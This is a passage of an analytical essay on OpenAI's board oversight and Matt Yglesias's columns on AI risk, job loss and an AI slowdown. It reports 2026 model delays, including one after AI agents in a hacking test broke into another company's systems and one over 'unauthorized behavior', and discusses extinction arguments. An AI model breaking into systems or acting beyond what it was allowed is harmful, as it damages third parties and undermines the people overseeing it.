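Blocking a release is a milder step than firing a chief executive, because nobody loses a job and the staff do not have to choose sides overnight. But the company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations, so it may depend on the people it oversees for much of its information, as the directors did in 2023. If those leaders defied the committee, the board's last resort would be to fire them, which failed in 2023.

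OpenAI did hold back models in 2026. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had judged the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. It had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in a hacking test broke into another company's systems. Four weeks after publishing this, OpenAI delayed a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were concerned about unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

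These delays are good evidence that a commercial AI company will sometimes put off a product for the sake of safety. They are much weaker evidence that a nonprofit board can restrain one, because neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee, and Altman was himself calling for the industry to slow down. A harder test of the board would be a case where Altman wanted to release a model and the committee did not.

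The financial stakes have grown since the 2023 crisis. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. That is more than ten times the valuation in the share sale that the crisis put at risk. A listing would also bring in the scattered shareholders whom Hart and Zingales had in mind. The foundation's right to choose the directors should protect the company from a hostile bidder, but it would not stop engineers from leaving if a board decision wiped out much of their shares' value.

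## What Yglesias has written about AI companies since 2024

Yglesias returned to AI in August 2024, nine months after the crisis at OpenAI, and has since written about extinction, jobs, taxes and economic growth. He does not discuss company boards, OpenAI's restructuring or Musk's lawsuit in the parts of these columns that are free to read. He argues that governments should deal with the harm AI might cause, a view compatible with either supporting or opposing the directors' decision to fire Altman.

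### Doomers, optimists and normalizers

In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias complained that people kept dividing the argument over AI into "doomers" and optimists, when he thought neither label fit. People who worry about AI safety say that a powerful technology could do terrible harm if we develop it heedlessly, and that we shouldn't. Apart from a few internet personalities, hardly any of them say that humanity is doomed. He compared AI to electricity. A completely unregulated market in power generation would cause unacceptable pollution and death, but nobody calls people who want to regulate utilities "electricity doomers".

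Yglesias suspected that most of the optimists did not expect AI to be very powerful. A handful may sincerely want machines to take over from people. He thought the rest, like the industry's detractors, see AI as the latest round of Silicon Valley hype but feel more warmly about hype. He called both groups "normalizers" because they have the same opinions about AI that people have about crypto or social media. Some worry about algorithmic bias or monopoly, while others want to make money from start-ups. They are all "superintelligence skeptics", so the real disagreement is about how powerful AI will become.

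The electricity comparison is a good answer to the name-calling, but it is less helpful on how to regulate. Officials have over a century of experience with power plants and can measure their emissions, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. Yglesias's division also barely accounts for people who expect superintelligence and still oppose rules, perhaps because they trust the companies more than the government. And it doesn't fit the dispute at OpenAI. Altman and the directors who fired him were all running an organization founded to build AGI, so they presumably agreed that powerful AI was coming.

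### Who has to deal with the downsides

In March 2025 Yglesias (2025) published *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, warning in the subheading that "policy needs to adjust". In May, in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, he said more about who should adjust it. He argued that making policy is largely about dealing with downsides. House fires, for example, no longer seem like a big national problem, partly because people, mostly through government, set up fire departments and wrote building codes.

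Yglesias criticized Vice President JD Vance for telling the columnist Ross Douthat that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. Vance's example was the bank teller, a job that survived cash machines. Yglesias replied that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Vance also imagined that truck drivers would get more sleep and concentrate on the last mile of delivery. Yglesias pointed out that driverless taxis already work in several American cities, and that self-driving trucks are appealing because they don't need drivers.

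Yglesias comes closest to discussing companies' duties in a passage about traffic. If self-driving cars make long rides pleasant, people will take more of them and the roads will clog. Economists have a well-known remedy, congestion pricing, which charges people for driving on busy roads. Yglesias thought it was fine for an engineer or businessperson to dismiss the problem by saying that easy solutions exist. Politicians can't do this, he wrote, because "they are the ones who need to deliver the solutions". He similarly warned that Social Security and Medicare, which payroll taxes fund, could go bankrupt sooner if AI shrinks wages as a share of the economy, even while the country gets richer.

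The examples don't support an argument against self-governance. A car company can't put a toll on every road or rewrite the tax code, however conscientious its directors are, but an AI company can refuse to release a dangerous model. Governments could also act in that case, and Yglesias did not say whether he would rely on them or on company boards. He mentioned a "global doom scenario" as one possible outcome of AI progress, but nearly all of the column is about the milder possibility of ordinary economic upheaval.

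Yglesias was not sure politicians were up to the job. He thought people in tech were partly right that politicians don't understand AI, though in his experience people in tech don't understand economics or public policy very well either. He also admitted that his remedies, such as taxing pollution and scrapping costly regulations, were ideas he had favored for ten or fifteen years, and that they weren't creative enough.

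One reader compared the column with a 2015 Vox article in which Yglesias told people to be terrified that robots would *not* take their jobs, since productivity would then stagnate. The reader thought the two pieces could be complementary, which seems right, because automation can make a country richer while its tax system fails to spread the gains.

### How AI might kill us

By the end of 2025, Yglesias thought AI was an even bigger story than most people realized, as he wrote in *Cyborg Slow Boring* (Yglesias 2025). He had some experience with it, using language models for literature reviews that he would once have had a person do. The reviews were worse in some important ways, but so fast and cheap that he could order many more of them.

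Three weeks later, a reader asked him why anyone thought AI could wipe out humanity. The only direct answer the reader had found was that armies might let AI control nuclear weapons, which they could simply choose not to do. In *Why A.I. might kill us*, Yglesias (2026) began his reply by arguing that people have pushed chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants toward extinction. He believes these are the most intelligent animals after humans. He wrote that people mostly acted without malice, for their own reasons, and that the animals could not fight back effectively. This overstates the case for dolphins, since several species are plentiful, but it is a better argument than the one from the *Terminator* films because it requires neither nuclear weapons nor a hostile machine.

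It does require an AI whose own aims conflict with ours. In April 2026, a reader attacked a similar assumption in the comments on a later Slow Boring column. The reader belonged to the rationality community, a movement devoted to clear thinking in which many people worry about AI. The reader argued that Bostrom's argument works only if an AI pursues some very simple goal, whereas modern AI has turned out to be good at learning complicated rules that depend on context, and asked why it couldn't learn to act like a smart and devoted assistant. The reader also found it suspicious that computer scientists had come up with a danger that only they could avert, and wished the community had set up institutions to try to disprove it.

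The first objection weakens the picture of a machine obsessed with one goal. But an AI can follow complicated rules most of the time and still break them when it matters, as OpenAI's agents did in the 2026 hacking test. The suspicion about motives is fair, although it applies at least as much to people who make money by saying AI is safe.

### Whether the companies' warnings are marketing

The April column also mentioned Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, her husband. One commenter thought it odd that Yglesias had not identified her as the sister of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Yglesias's view of the company and its warnings is not clear from the comments.

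Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, from February 2026, is better evidence of how seriously he takes the labs. He had planned an article about how talented people might return to teaching if AI destroyed a lot of office work. Schools once employed many of the most talented women in America because few other careers were open to them. A colleague asked whether AI would also make a traditional education less valuable. He got another objection from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that the timing didn't work because teacher recruitment would change slowly while AI kept advancing. He concluded that nearly every policy question beyond the very short term now becomes an argument about the future of AI.

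The economist Brad DeLong (2026) quoted and summarized more of the column in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*. Yglesias did not know whether AI would level off as one more big invention or become a superintelligence. He took the labs' ambitions at face value. In his account, they talked less about selling products than about building AI that improves AI, so that the step from GPT-5 to a GPT-7 in 2031 would be dramatically larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

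DeLong thought Yglesias had partly believed the hype. It reminded him of San Francisco's crypto enthusiasts, though he granted that AI would matter more than crypto and had more genuine technologists behind it. He saw language models as a very good way of searching and remixing what people have already written, and called them "our tools, not our masters". He added that people have always had to decide how much to invest in solving the next decade's problems, and that giving up because everything might change is not rational.

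He is right about that last point, since uncertainty is a reason to look for policies that would help in either future. But his history is less reassuring than he intended, because growth has jumped before and could do so again. By his own estimates, technology improved by about 100% per century during the Industrial Revolution and by 2% a year after 1875, which would multiply it about sevenfold in a century. It is also hard to describe a model with Astra's hacking skills as a way of searching old writing.

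Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) was not a reply to Yglesias, but it criticized the companies more harshly. It said that OpenAI's affiliates want slow-moving federal oversight without interference from state regulators, while Anthropic backs heavier regulation that suits its image as the ethical vendor. It called both positions "more marketing than principled concern about safety", because both companies profit from the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important challenge.

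AI companies surely do profit from the idea that AI is dangerous, but that doesn't make the idea false. Smoke alarm companies benefit from the fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI delayed models in 2026, though a delay can advertise how powerful a model is. Toner and McCauley called for government regulation after leaving OpenAI's board, when they no longer had a product to promote.

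The practical disagreement is over what voters want. Schneier on Security treated local campaigns against data centers as the starting point for a broader fight. Yglesias had been doubtful in February, when commentators in Politico and The New Republic were predicting or urging a revolt against AI. In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, Yglesias (2026) argued that opponents of data centers were worried about local impacts, not AI. If so, a politician who blocks a data center may not have public support for restraining the company that wanted it.

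### Whether a slowdown would sink the economy

In September 2026 Yglesias answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who had been asking people worried about AI, whom Yglesias calls safetyists, to make predictions that an investor could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) split the safetyists' thesis in two. They believe that AI will become much more powerful and transform the world, and that this has a nontrivial chance of causing human extinction. Their policy advice rests on the second belief, but the first matters most to an investor, and the most extreme optimists share it. Safetyists had told Yglesias to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and to get a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he did not do. The opposite bet would be that AI is a bubble.

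Someone who fears AI might still own AI stocks. If AI kills everyone, no investment will be worth anything, so it makes sense to invest for the futures in which people survive. Rising share prices can therefore be evidence that powerful AI is coming without being much evidence of how dangerous it will be. Cowen's challenge still has some force, because a person who thought there was an 85% chance of extinction soon would have reason to save less and spend more now. Yglesias acknowledged that the size of the risk matters mathematically, and found it "a little embarrassing" that the safetyist view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

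A reader then asked about slowing AI down, which the reader thought only an international agreement could do without leaving companies and nations to race each other. The reader also feared that a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. Yglesias set aside "the substantive question about A.I. governance" and answered only the economic one. He wrote that people see how much data-center construction has contributed to recent growth, subtract it, and conclude that growth would be far lower without it. He called this partial equilibrium thinking, which means changing one thing while holding the rest of the economy fixed.

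If the economy is growing by 3% a year and data centers account for one percentage point of that, growth without them would still be above 2%, because some of the electricians, building materials and money they use would go into housing or factories. Yglesias suspected that the Trump administration had simply subtracted the full point, and that this had led it to present itself as the AI industry's greatest friend when it could have reassured voters about electricity prices.

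His argument is strongest over a period of several years. In the months after a crash, investors who have lost money may cut their spending, and an electrician can't move to a housing project that nobody has financed yet. A gradual slowdown agreed in advance would give people more time to adjust. That weakens one objection to an international agreement, but it doesn't answer the objection Yglesias raised in 2022, that rival powers will not stop while others continue.

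The argument could not have reassured OpenAI's directors much either. An economy can make up for a smaller AI industry by building more of something else, such as housing, but that would not have compensated OpenAI's staff for worthless shares.
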